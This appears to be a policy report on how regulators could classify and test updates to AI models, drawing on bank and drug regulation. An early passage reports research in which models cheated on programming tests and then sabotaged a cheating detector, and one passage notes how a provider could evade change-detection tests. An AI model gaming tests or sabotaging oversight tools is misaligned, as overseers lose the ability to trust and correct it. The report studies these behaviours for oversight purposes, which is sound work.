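Later work has mostly confirmed the effect and made it easier to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. It appeared in three model families, including in a model with only half a billion weights, and in some cases 40% of answers were misaligned.

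To explain why some retrained models misbehave, OpenAI researchers looked inside them and found patterns of activity that corresponded to different characters (Wang and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One "toxic persona" pattern predicted which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. A developer who knows about the fault can therefore often repair it with little extra training, so finding the fault is harder than fixing it.

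These experiments used deliberately bad data, and no developer would knowingly train a product to hide security holes. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) came closer to normal practice. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, used some of the company's real training tasks and let a model learn to cheat on programming tests, for example by making a test program exit early and report success. The setting was still partly artificial because they had first taught the model about such tricks.

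After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the bad behaviour persisted in tasks where it acted as an agent. A regulator who looked only at chat tests would have thought the model was fixed.

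None of this means that most narrow updates have broad effects. Developers normally mix safety examples into their training and test the result, and thousands of small changes have presumably done no harm. But a regulator can't safely exempt an update because its training data are few or concern a single subject. (Whether a developer can prove that an update did only what it was meant to do is taken up in "Can tests show that an update stayed within its limits?")

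### What can outsiders check?

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic explained these incidents after users had complained. If nobody complains, outsiders have to rely on what providers publish. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on up to 29 questions about versions, change logs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations and outside monitoring. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

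Despite their low scores, seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, and six compare those results across versions. But the results are hard to connect to a product. All nine offer versioned identifiers, but only Anthropic names a fixed snapshot as the one it evaluated. It gets only partial credit because some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so not all of its figures describe the model that customers use.

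Customers can't match the results in GPT-5's forty-page safety report to the dated model they request. The report gives results for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Customers can request gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which dated snapshot produced its results. Even when a reply includes a dated name, customers have to trust that the provider has reported it accurately. None of the nine providers has solved this problem.

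The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to GPT-5 models that is absent from OpenAI's own API. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which hosts the same model, does not. A regulator who wanted filings to describe what people actually use would need them from hosts as well as developers.

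One author did all the scoring. The other then checked the more than 270 evidence entries for consistency and factual errors, but did not score the providers independently. Another rater might have decided some borderline cases differently, which matters most for the ranking. The finding that no provider offers a full link is more reliable, because the authors searched specifically for counterexamples. However, it covers only public information, and a company may keep excellent records that it doesn't publish.

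Companies' terms can also discourage outsiders from testing. Six of the nine restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broader bans on using the service to compete. Cohere is the only one that explicitly prohibits benchmarking. It also has the highest percentage score after adjusting for its lack of a consumer chatbot. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, along with triggers for disclosure and re-evaluation (see "What should a materiality threshold measure?").

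### Detecting a change from the answers

Outsiders can sometimes detect an undisclosed change by comparing answers from before and after. An early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of programming answers that ran as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. Much of the fall came from the June version wrapping its code in formatting marks that the test treated as errors. This change could have broken a customer's software, but it didn't mean that GPT-4 had lost the ability to program.

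Proving that a model has changed is hard because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model completes "The sky was" with "blue" 60% of the time and "grey" 40%, and an update makes the two equally likely. An outsider would need nearly 400 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) reduced the number of answers in *Model Equality Testing* by using longer ones and many prompts. They collect one sample of answers from a reference model and another from the API, then measure how similar the texts are. If both come from the same model, answers from different samples should resemble each other as much as answers within a sample do. The test statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

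$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(a,a')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(a,b)],$$

where *a* and *a′* are answers from the reference, *b* and *b′* are answers from the API, and *k* measures the similarity of two texts, here by comparing them character by character. The result is zero if the two distributions are the same. To see how large a gap chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffle the answers between the samples many times and recalculate it.

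With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across alterations such as quantisation, though it missed some types much more often. When applied to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, the test showed that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's published weights. Customers of those 11 services were not getting the exact model Meta had released, though the one they got was not necessarily worse.

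Using log-probabilities is cheaper than estimating the probability from hundreds of answers. Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), a model calculates a probability for every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. In the example, a single request before the update would show about −0.51 for "blue", the logarithm of 0.6, and one afterwards would show about −0.69, the logarithm of 0.5.

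The log probabilities an API returns vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because of how the hardware processes many requests together. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) therefore repeats a request for a single token and compares averages. It detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, so an independent group could afford to run it on many services every day.

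*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2026) proposes another method for the many services that don't return log-probabilities. It finds prompts on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, then tracks which one the model returns, since even a tiny change in the model can alter the result. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also rely only on the text of answers, but suitable prompts were easy to find only for models that don't reason before answering.

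These methods could help regulators enforce a filing rule. If a test indicates a change and the provider has filed nothing, the regulator has a reason to ask questions. However, a test with a 5% false positive rate, run weekly on a model that never changed, would still produce two or three false alarms a year.

A detected change may also be trivial. One step of fine-tuning or a move to different hardware could trigger the most sensitive test without any effect users would notice. But the faulty medicine classifier from the Monday package might not trigger it if the test prompts never mentioned medicines. Testing an API also would not show what had happened in a company's chatbot, since the two may run different versions.

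A provider that wanted to hide a change could also, for example, recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested detection methods against such evasions and found that those relying on text alone had trouble with subtle or adaptive substitutions.

### Linking a filing to the running system

Every filing regime assumes that the product in use is the one in the file. An insurance department can check this by recalculating a customer's premium from the filed rates and comparing it with the bill. A drug inspector can analyse tablets taken from a pharmacy. If an AI regulator can't make a similar check, its approval covers only the filed document, not the model in use, and a company could quietly release a different model with little risk of being caught. An honest company could also lose track of what it was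 running, as xAI did in July 2025.

Content hashes, such as Replicate's labels for hosted models, could supply part of the link. Changing one character of a file produces a completely different hash. Nobody can practically construct a second file with the same hash, or work out the contents of a large file of weights from its hash. A company could therefore give a regulator the hash of its weights without handing over the weights.

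For a chatbot, the filing would need to list hashes of the weights, system prompt, safety classifiers, routing rules and settings such as thinking time. The company could then hash the whole list, attach the result to each answer and keep a log. If someone complained about an answer, the regulator could look up its hash to find out which filed version, if any, had produced it.

The company would have to hash the instructions the model receives, after its software has assembled them. On the night of 7 July, that hash would have changed with the first affected reply, even though the hash of xAI's published prompt would have stayed the same. The company would have to leave out material that differs with every request, such as a user's post or web search results, or the hash would be different for every reply.

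A hash also needs a trustworthy source, because a dishonest company's server could report the hash of the approved version while running another. An inspector with access to the servers could check which version is running. Cai and colleagues point to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can sign a statement of what software they have loaded. A regulator could verify the signature from outside, although the company would need suitable hardware and have to run every relevant component inside the protected area.

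A matching hash would show only that the running files were the filed ones. OpenAI knew exactly which version of GPT-4o it was running in April 2025, and every hash would have matched a correct filing. The same is true of the Claude Code bug, which was in code that Anthropic meant to release. A mismatch wouldn't show the size of a change, since correcting a typo in the system prompt alters the hash as completely as replacing the model does.

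## What should a materiality threshold measure?

A hash can show that a developer changed a system, but a regulator also needs to know whether the change matters. Insurance regulators measure rate changes in money, and even their percentage bands miss changes in how premiums are divided among policyholders. AI changes have no equally natural unit, so existing rules and proposals use five measures: the computation spent on further training, dangerous capabilities gained, changes in behaviour, the component changed, and new uses or users.

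### Computation, capability and behaviour

Training compute is the easiest quantity to measure. The main example in force is the European Commission's test for outside companies, which is whether they used more than a third of the original model's compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and that others can verify it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A compute threshold catches a long second round of training but misses every change to prompts, tools and classifiers. It also misses retraining that uses little compute, such as the retraining on ten examples that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

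Lawmakers can set different compute thresholds for different subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in general but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both thresholds measured the computation used to train a model rather than what the model could do.

A capability threshold measures whether the updated model can do something dangerous that the earlier one couldn't, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon. Biden's order also had a broader, capability-based definition that covered models with such abilities even if their developers had added safeguards. An earlier version of California's SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024, but legislators replaced that test with a cost threshold after critics objected that the bill would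 stifle innovation.

A materiality threshold based on capability catches a cheap round of retraining that makes a model much better at hacking. It misses a loosened safeguard, because that change only gives users access to an ability the model already had.

A behaviour threshold compares how the old and new versions of a model respond to the same prompts. China's refusal standard also measures behaviour, but it sets a pass mark for each version and doesn't limit the change between them. If a model went from refusing 99.9% of the questions it should refuse to refusing 95.5%, it would still pass, although it would now answer 45 times as many of them. A limit on the change would catch this drop, but not a fault that the test questions don't cover, like the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

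### Components and uses

A regulator can also list the parts of a system and attach a duty to any change in a listed part. Drug regulators do this when they treat a new way of sterilising an injectable drug as a major change. The developer can apply this rule without running a test, because it knows which part it is editing. The rule would have covered the edits to Grok's prompt. It would also have covered xAI's July code update if the list had included the software that assembles the model's instructions. But the rule treats a corrected typo the same as a rewritten safety instruction, and it can't trigger a filing for a change the developer made by accident.

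The remaining measure is who uses the system, what they use it for, and how independently it acts. Medical device law relies heavily on this measure. Under it, opening a chatbot to 13-year-olds or allowing it to send emails without asking counts as a material change, even if every answer stays the same. The measure doesn't detect when a model gets worse at its existing job, and it can miss new uses because users find them without telling anybody.

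The table applies each measure to five updates of the kind a developer might release in an ordinary month. The compute column uses the Commission's one-third test, and the component column assumes that the list of components includes the weights.

| Update | Compute | Dangerous capability | Behaviour | Component | New use or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system-prompt edit asks for shorter answers | No | No | Only if the tests cover tasks that need long answers | Yes | No |
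| A new tool lets the chatbot send emails unprompted | No | Perhaps, if testers try the model with the tool | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| A looser classifier lets through some overdose questions | No | No | Yes, if the tests include such questions | Yes | No |
| Quantisation makes the model cheaper to run | No | No | Only if answers change noticeably | Yes | No |
| Retraining with 2% extra compute makes the model much better at hacking | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes | No |

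A regulator using compute alone would review none of these five updates, while one using components alone would review all of them. The middle columns better separate serious updates from trivial ones, but several of their entries depend on what the testers think to ask.

### Different triggers for different duties

One way round this is to use several measures and attach a different duty to each. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers.

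- **Capability.** This trigger applies if an update moves benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly changes refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or adds a dangerous ability. The developer must then evaluate the system again in full, and the EU may have to reconsider who counts as the model's provider.
- **Drift.** Here the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a calibrated limit, whether or not anybody can say that they got worse. One way to measure this is to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists from before and after. The developer must update its documentation.
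- **Component.** The developer changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, inference budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). It must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The faulty Monday package would always set off the component trigger, so the developer would have to disclose that it had changed the medicine classifier. It would have to do a full evaluation only if the safety questions included overdoses and the new classifier answered enough of the questions differently. If the questions didn't include overdoses, an outsider who read the log could at least ask why nobody had tested for them.

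The proposal sensibly attaches the lightest duty to the trigger that will go off most often. It is weakest on new uses. Adding a tool that sends emails requires only a log entry unless tests reveal a dangerous ability, and opening a chatbot to younger users might not set off any trigger. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numbers only as illustrations and leave open which behaviours should count. They also expect companies to do well on a known set of test questions while their models' behaviour changes in ways the questions don't cover. Rotating the questions, or giving trusted outsiders secret ones, would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

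*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. This approach doesn't require measuring the size of a change. Suppose an auditor accepts a model's biological safeguards on the assumptions that a classifier screens every answer and that the model cannot order laboratory supplies. Giving the model a purchasing tool would cancel that finding, however small the change to the code. The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires a new report when something undermines the old one's reasoning.

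This works only for assumptions that somebody thought to write down. An auditor of GPT-4o in early 2025 might not have listed that the main reward signal helped restrain flattery. Brundage and colleagues would therefore add reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

### How EU banks sort changes to their risk models

Banking supervisors have used numerical thresholds for model updates for more than a decade. A bank must hold capital to absorb losses, and the amount depends on its risk-weighted exposures. These are its loans and other claims, each multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk. Some banks have permission to calculate the weights with their own models. A model that rates borrowers as safer lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a motive to prefer such a model.

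The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) therefore sorts changes in credit-risk models partly by how far they reduce risk-weighted exposures.

| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A fall of 1.5% across the whole banking group, or of 15% or more for the loans the model covers | Get permission first |
| A smaller fall, but at least 5% for the loans the model covers | Give notice at least two months before |
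| Any other change, including a rise | Give notice afterwards, at least once a year |

The regulation also lists kinds of change that belong in a heavier tier whatever their numerical effect, and the percentages are meant to catch changes those lists miss.

As an example of the percentage tests alone, suppose a banking group has €200 billion of risk-weighted exposures, including €40 billion in mortgages and €5 billion in car loans. A new mortgage model lowers the mortgage figure by 9%, or €3.6 billion. That is below the 15% limit for a single model, but it is 1.8% of the group's total, so the bank needs permission. If a new car-loan model also lowers its figure by 9%, the group's total falls by only 0.2%, and two months' notice is enough. The same percentage change is subject to a stricter requirement when more money depends on the model. An AI rule could similarly set stricter requirements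 for changes to models with more users.

Banks run the old and new versions on the same loans as of the same date, so growth in lending doesn't distort the comparison.

These percentages are still in force. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for banks, proposed amendments in March 2026 that would keep all three, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted the draft yet. EBA's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026) would shorten the list of changes that need permission regardless of their numerical effect, which would mean relying more on the percentages. Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network would stay on the list. Cleaning up the data and recalibrating the model would normally need only prior notice.

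The EBA shortened the list because requests for permission had delayed improvements to models and left supervisors little time to investigate problems they had spotted themselves. The European Central Bank carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' requests prompted more than 90% of them (ECB, 2026). An AI regulator with too long a list of material changes would probably also spend most of its time reviewing developers' requests.

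Since 1 October 2026, the ECB has also normally let a bank start using a materially changed model soon after it submits a complete application, provided that the bank's own control staff confirm that the model complies. But until the ECB has investigated the model on site, the bank can't reduce its risk weights below 98% of their current level. If the new mortgage model rates borrowers as safer and would cut the €40 billion to €36.4 billion, the bank must until then hold capital as if the figure were €39.2 billion, so it gets less than a quarter of the reduction.

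Something similar could work for AI. A developer might release a retrained model immediately but keep the old safety classifier in front of it until the regulator had reviewed the case for a looser one. Users would get most of the improvement while the regulator reviewed the riskiest part of the update.

### The average effect or the worst-affected group?

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) proposes a test for AI systems that help US government agencies make decisions. An update is material if it significantly affects outcomes, the reasoning behind them, or the people involved. For a system that assesses disability claims, the agency would check whether the approval rate had moved by more than a limit it had set in advance. It would also check whether different evidence now drove the decisions, whether some groups did worse, and whether the model had a new architecture.

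After a material change, the agency would have to update its file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. These steps are less demanding than the full public procedure for making a rule. But Caputo argues that if an update in effect rewrites the standard for who qualifies, the agency has amended its rule and should follow the procedure for amending rules.

The approval rate alone would be a poor test of materiality. It could stay the same while approvals fell for one group and rose for another, just as an insurer's updated model can raise young drivers' premiums without changing the average. Caputo addresses this by looking at groups separately. The rate could also change because different people had applied, so the agency should run both versions of the model on the same past cases, as banks do with their loans.

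Bank supervisors face the same problem within a single model. If a new version lowers the risk weights for risky small firms and raises them for safe ones, total risk-weighted exposure may hardly change. The EBA draft would require permission for a change that fundamentally alters how the model ranks borrowers or distributes them across grades. It gives banks generous discretion by letting each one define the measure and the limit.

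A chatbot has no approval rate, but a developer can measure the share of dangerous questions its safeguards stop. A test might contain 10,000 such questions, including 200 about overdoses. If an update reduces the share of overdose questions stopped from 95% to 60% and changes nothing else, the safeguards miss 70 more questions, and the overall rate falls by only 0.7 percentage points. Under a threshold of one percentage point for the whole test, the update would not count as material.

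Separate limits for each subject would catch it, but the more limits there are, the more likely an update is to fail one by chance (see "Can tests show that an update stayed within its limits?"). A regulator could reasonably set separate limits for a short list of severe harms, with children as a separate user group, and accept an average for everything else.

### Should changes that add protection move faster?

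US drug companies can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves the change, and the bank thresholds for credit risk ignore changes that raise capital requirements. An equivalent AI rule would let a developer tighten a safeguard immediately but require it to wait for approval to loosen one. Urgent repairs, such as OpenAI's late-night edit to the system prompt during the GPT-4o episode, would benefit most.

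It is often unclear, though, which way a change points. A classifier that blocks more questions about overdoses may prevent some suicides, but it may also refuse a parent whose child has just swallowed pills. The 2014 bank regulation itself is not consistent about direction. For models of trading losses, its thresholds count rises as well as falls. (A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on RTS for materiality assessment for alternative internal model changes* reports a separate regulation for a newer class of these models, in force since November 2025.)

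The EBA draft does consider the direction of a change when a bank alters how it checks its own models. If the bank makes those checks "unequivocally" more lenient, for example by dropping a test without a replacement or lowering a pass mark, it must give notice beforehand. Most other changes, including those with mixed effects, need only later notice. For AI, by contrast, the fast route should probably be open only to changes that clearly add protection. Otherwise a developer could describe almost any new classifier as an improvement.

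In some cases, a regulator could tell from the design alone whether a change makes a safeguard stricter. If a developer keeps the old classifier and adds another that can only block more answers, everything the old one blocked stays blocked, though overblocking can also hurt people. A replacement classifier might allow some answers the old one blocked, even if it blocks more in total. The developer would have to make this judgment first, because an urgent repair can't wait for an official, but it should file the change promptly so that the regulator can reverse the decision.

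### Who classifies the change?

AI companies already set triggers for testing their own models, and the early ones were based on computation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods, so doubling computation while using a method that is twice as efficient raises it fourfold. OpenAI's first framework used a twofold increase and Google DeepMind's used a sixfold increase, so the companies evidently had no agreed basis for the number.

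In October 2024 Anthropic changed its trigger to cover any model "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen fourfold in fields relevant to the risks, or if it had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic said it had doubled this allowance from three months because the shorter interval would have favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The policy's third version, from February 2026, relies instead on risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model.

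OpenAI's 2025 framework also moved away from a fixed multiple. It covers new frontier models, smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. These triggers fit the risks better than a count of operations does, but the company itself decides what is significant.

A company can also change its triggers. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their own accounts of the revisions, the companies left out 30% of the material changes and described about another third only in general terms. They were less likely to disclose that a commitment had been weakened than that one had been strengthened.

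A language model did the first round of coding and Zhu checked about a third of it individually, but no second person coded the documents independently. Some commitments may have been weakened for sensible reasons, because they proved impractical. Still, the finding is awkward for California, where a large developer's framework determines which updates need a public report. The developer can raise the threshold by editing its framework, although it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

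The alternative, in which the regulator classifies every update, would need officials to read each one before deciding whether it deserved reading. Drug and bank regulators both let companies classify changes first. What they add is a set of rules that the company did not write, and the bank rules have several that an AI regulator could copy:

- A bank that is in doubt must choose the heavier tier.
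- It may not split one material change into smaller ones. Under the EBA draft, different modifications that it makes at the same time also count as one.
- The draft expects the bank's internal validation staff to assess the classification.
- When a bank gives prior notice, the supervisor has two months to challenge the tier.

The rule on simultaneous changes would have mattered for GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update combined several changes that each looked harmless alone. The rule about doubt would have helped less, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle, and a company that is confident but wrong will file in the lightest tier in good faith.

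A regulator needs to check some of the updates that companies classify as minor. If a developer puts fifty updates a year in the lightest tier and five of them belong in a higher tier, an official who examines ten at random has about a 69% chance of drawing at least one of the five. The official would then have to recognise the mistake, which requires access to both versions of the model and a good set of tests.

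## Can tests show that an update stayed within its limits?

Suppose an official tests a supposedly minor update on 3,000 dangerous questions, and the new version refuses every one. Its true failure rate, the share of such questions it would answer, could still be above zero. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance of no failures in 3,000 questions would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or just under 5%. A clean result on about 3,000 questions therefore supports a failure rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

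If the model fails once, the official needs about 4,700 questions to support the same claim. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and resemble what users ask. Three thousand rewordings of thirty questions would reveal little about how the model responds to other questions. A failure rate of 0.1% may also be too high, since at that rate a chatbot that received a million dangerous questions a month would answer a thousand of them. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million questions without a failure.

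### False alarms and slow drift

Weekly testing makes false alarms likely. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless updates, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 independent harmless updates is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Setting separate limits for different subjects makes false alarms more likely still. With ten limits, each tested independently at the same 5% false-alarm rate, a harmless update has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

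A regulator could demand stronger evidence before each alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year down to 5%, each weekly test could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless updates. The tester would then need about two and a half times as many questions to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real fault. It would take fewer questions to repeat only failed tests, using fresh questions, and act only if the update fails twice. This would cut the yearly chance of a false alarm to 12%, but a fault that each test detects 80% of the time would go undetected 36% of the time.

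Slow deterioration is harder to detect. Suppose a safety classifier lets through 5% of dangerous questions, and each weekly update raises that share by 1% of its current value, to 5.05% after the first week. After 52 updates the share is 8.4%, which is 68% higher than at the start. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a tester would need more than two million questions per version after the first week, but only about 670 after the full year. A tester who compares each version only with the previous week's will therefore probably never detect the deterioration.

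Medical statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from trials in which each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, an update was allowed to lower either sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients the software correctly clears) by up to 5 percentage points if it improved the other. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them. Every update met this rule when compared with the one before, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Twenty such updates would lower both by 12.5 points.

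One remedy is to compare every version with a fixed reference, as FDA advises device makers to do with the version it last cleared. But a fixed reference does not prevent the loss of later gains. If the classifier improves until it misses 2% of dangerous questions and then returns to 5%, it is still no worse than the original. Feng and colleagues therefore propose comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. They also set an error budget, which caps the expected number of bad approvals within a rolling period. Each test uses some of the budget, which becomes available again once the test falls outside the period. In their simulations, this prevented the gradual decline.

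*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such corrections work only if the data keep the same distribution. People's questions to a chatbot change with the news and the school year. The tester can at least run the old and new versions on the same recent questions, provided the developer keeps the old version in working order, including its system prompt and classifiers.

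Another remedy is a rolling twelve-month limit on the total change, as in flex rating. Alaska's statute, in FindLaw's copy, sets the limit at 10%. Under the same limit, the classifier's tenth weekly rise of 1% would trigger a heavier duty. If an Alaskan insurer adopts loss estimates from a rating organisation, the total includes both the organisation's change and the insurer's own adjustment. An AI rule could similarly add a developer's update to the changes made by a company that builds on the model. A rolling limit slows the drift but doesn't cap it, so it works best alongside a fixed reference version.

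### Testing with repeated looks

Many testers watch results arrive and stop once the results look good enough. This invalidates an ordinary statistical test, because a bad update may look good for a while by luck. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) simulated updates that made unwanted changes at a rate of exactly 2%, the limit the updates were supposed to stay under. A tester who recalculated a standard 95% bound after every five samples wrongly passed 33% of them, instead of the intended 5%.

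Anytime-valid tests avoid this. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains that their error rate stays within the chosen limit no matter when the tester stops.

One way to build such a test is as a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the update fails on at least 0.1% of questions. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. The tester can therefore pass the update as soon as the money reaches $20.

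If the tester bets everything on a perfect record, each correct refusal multiplies the money by 1/0.999. It reaches $20 after about 3,000 refusals, as many as the ordinary test needs, but one failure loses everything. A cautious tester bets half the money on a perfect record and the rest on bets that can still pay off after a few failures. A perfect run then needs at most about 3,700 questions to reach $20, a modest increase in exchange for being able to check the results at any time.

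A developer can also spread one error allowance over an unlimited number of updates. Usama and Qadir allow a 3% chance of error on the first update, 0.76% on the second and steadily less on later ones, so that the total never exceeds 5%. For the 52nd update, a test without failures would need to be about four times as long as a single test with a 5% chance of error.

Many tests also need people to mark the answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces that work by running the old and new versions on the same inputs. When both give the same answer, the update made no difference, so people need to mark only a sample of the cases where they differ. For updates that needed marking, the median number of marked answers was 327, compared with 2,906 when people marked answers from all the traffic. If the share of answers that differ is smaller than the permitted loss of accuracy,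 nobody has to mark anything. The guarantees do not cover open-ended chat, and the largest language model tested had 1.4 billion weights, far fewer than a leading chatbot.

### Declaring where an update will act

The shortcut that needs no marking works only for updates that change little overall, and developers usually want an update to change something. Usama and Qadir instead test whether an update changed only what its developer said it would.

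Before training, the developer specifies a region of inputs, such as medical questions, in which the model's decisions may change. They call this region a declared change envelope. The developer publishes a hash of the specification, so it can't redraw the boundary afterwards around whatever happened to change. After training, it runs the old and new versions on the same ordinary traffic. Any changed decision outside the region counts as leakage:

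$$\lambda(E) = P(\Delta = 1 \mid x \notin E)$$

Here *x* is an input drawn from the traffic, *E* is the declared region, and Δ equals 1 if the two versions make different decisions on *x*. Leakage is the share of inputs outside the region on which the decision changes. If 10,000 questions fall outside the region and the new model chooses a different answer to 300 of them, the measured leakage is 3%. Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing which answers are right. A developer could get zero leakage by declaring every possible input, so it must also report what share of traffic the region covers.

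A limit on total change can't do the same job. If the region covers a share *m* of traffic, and the model changes its decision on a share λ_in of inputs inside it, the total share of changed decisions is

$$\phi = m\lambda_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\lambda$$

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to file science and technology news under business. The declared region, news classification, made up 8.9% of the traffic, and the model changed 23.7% of its decisions there. Those changes alone were 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit on total change would have rejected the update even if it had changed nothing outside the declared region. A 5% limit would have allowed the intended change, but it would also have passed an update that changed nothing in the declared region and 5.4% of decisions everywhere else.

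### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir measured leakage mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. They trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The table gives results for their two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Anchored training is a remedy explained below.

| Model and update | Changed decisions inside the declared region | Leakage, ordinary training | Leakage, anchored training |
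|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news filing | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news filing | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Across repeated runs, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that such updates changed were inside the declared region. Much of the change outside it would not have shown up in an accuracy score. The Qwen medical update raised accuracy outside medicine by 1.1 points, even though 7.7% of the answers there switched between right and wrong.

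The news update leaked so much partly because the training questions always listed the options in the same order. Science and technology was option D and business was option C, so the model learned to prefer C to D on unrelated questions too. A developer who read only the training instructions would have had no reason to expect this. Shuffling the options cut Qwen's leakage to 7.9%.

Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models on inputs outside the region. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities a model gives to possible answers have moved. Anchored training teaches the intended change while penalising such movement on a set of unlabelled prompts. These prompts need not come from outside the region, but they must have the same format as the questions the model will face.

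No ordinary medical, legal or news update to the two main models could be certified even at 5% leakage. With anchoring, all six updates could be, though some needed a stronger penalty than the one in the table. Certification took between 200 and 1,750 unlabelled samples, and new training runs also passed on questions the researchers had held back. Anchoring slightly reduced the gain in accuracy. Ordinary training raised Qwen's accuracy on medical questions by 2.8 points, compared with 1.5 to 2.2 points for anchored versions. Even with anchoring, no update to a third model, Mistral-7B, passed at 5% in most of the orders in which the researchers ran the test questions.

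Changing which requests the hardware processed together changed 0.7% of Qwen's multiple-choice answers and 0.95% of Llama's, even though neither model had been updated. A limit on changed answers much below 1% would therefore be impractical.

The variation was far larger in open-ended chat. Regrouping the requests changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's responses and 11% of Llama's, as judged by another model. Ordinary updates changed 40% to 51%, and anchored ones 23% to 40%. No update could be certified to a limit of 5% or even 10%. Even an unchanged model would fail those limits, so to make them usable, testers would need more repeatable hardware settings or a way to measure the change above the background variation.

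### What a pre-agreed plan could require

FDA's predetermined change control plans and the EU's exemption for planned changes both assume that a company can keep a change within the limits it described. Usama and Qadir's results are a reason to demand evidence that it can. A plan that permits "retraining on medical questions" describes the training data but doesn't limit where the model's behaviour will change.

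For software that makes decisions, a regulator could require the evidence in the plan. Before each retraining, the developer would declare the region, a maximum leakage and the traffic for the test. This would suit an intensive care alarm, which either sounds or doesn't, and a safety classifier, which either blocks a message or lets it through. The guarantee could not yet cover a chatbot's written answers, which is a serious gap because emergent misalignment shows up mainly in those answers.

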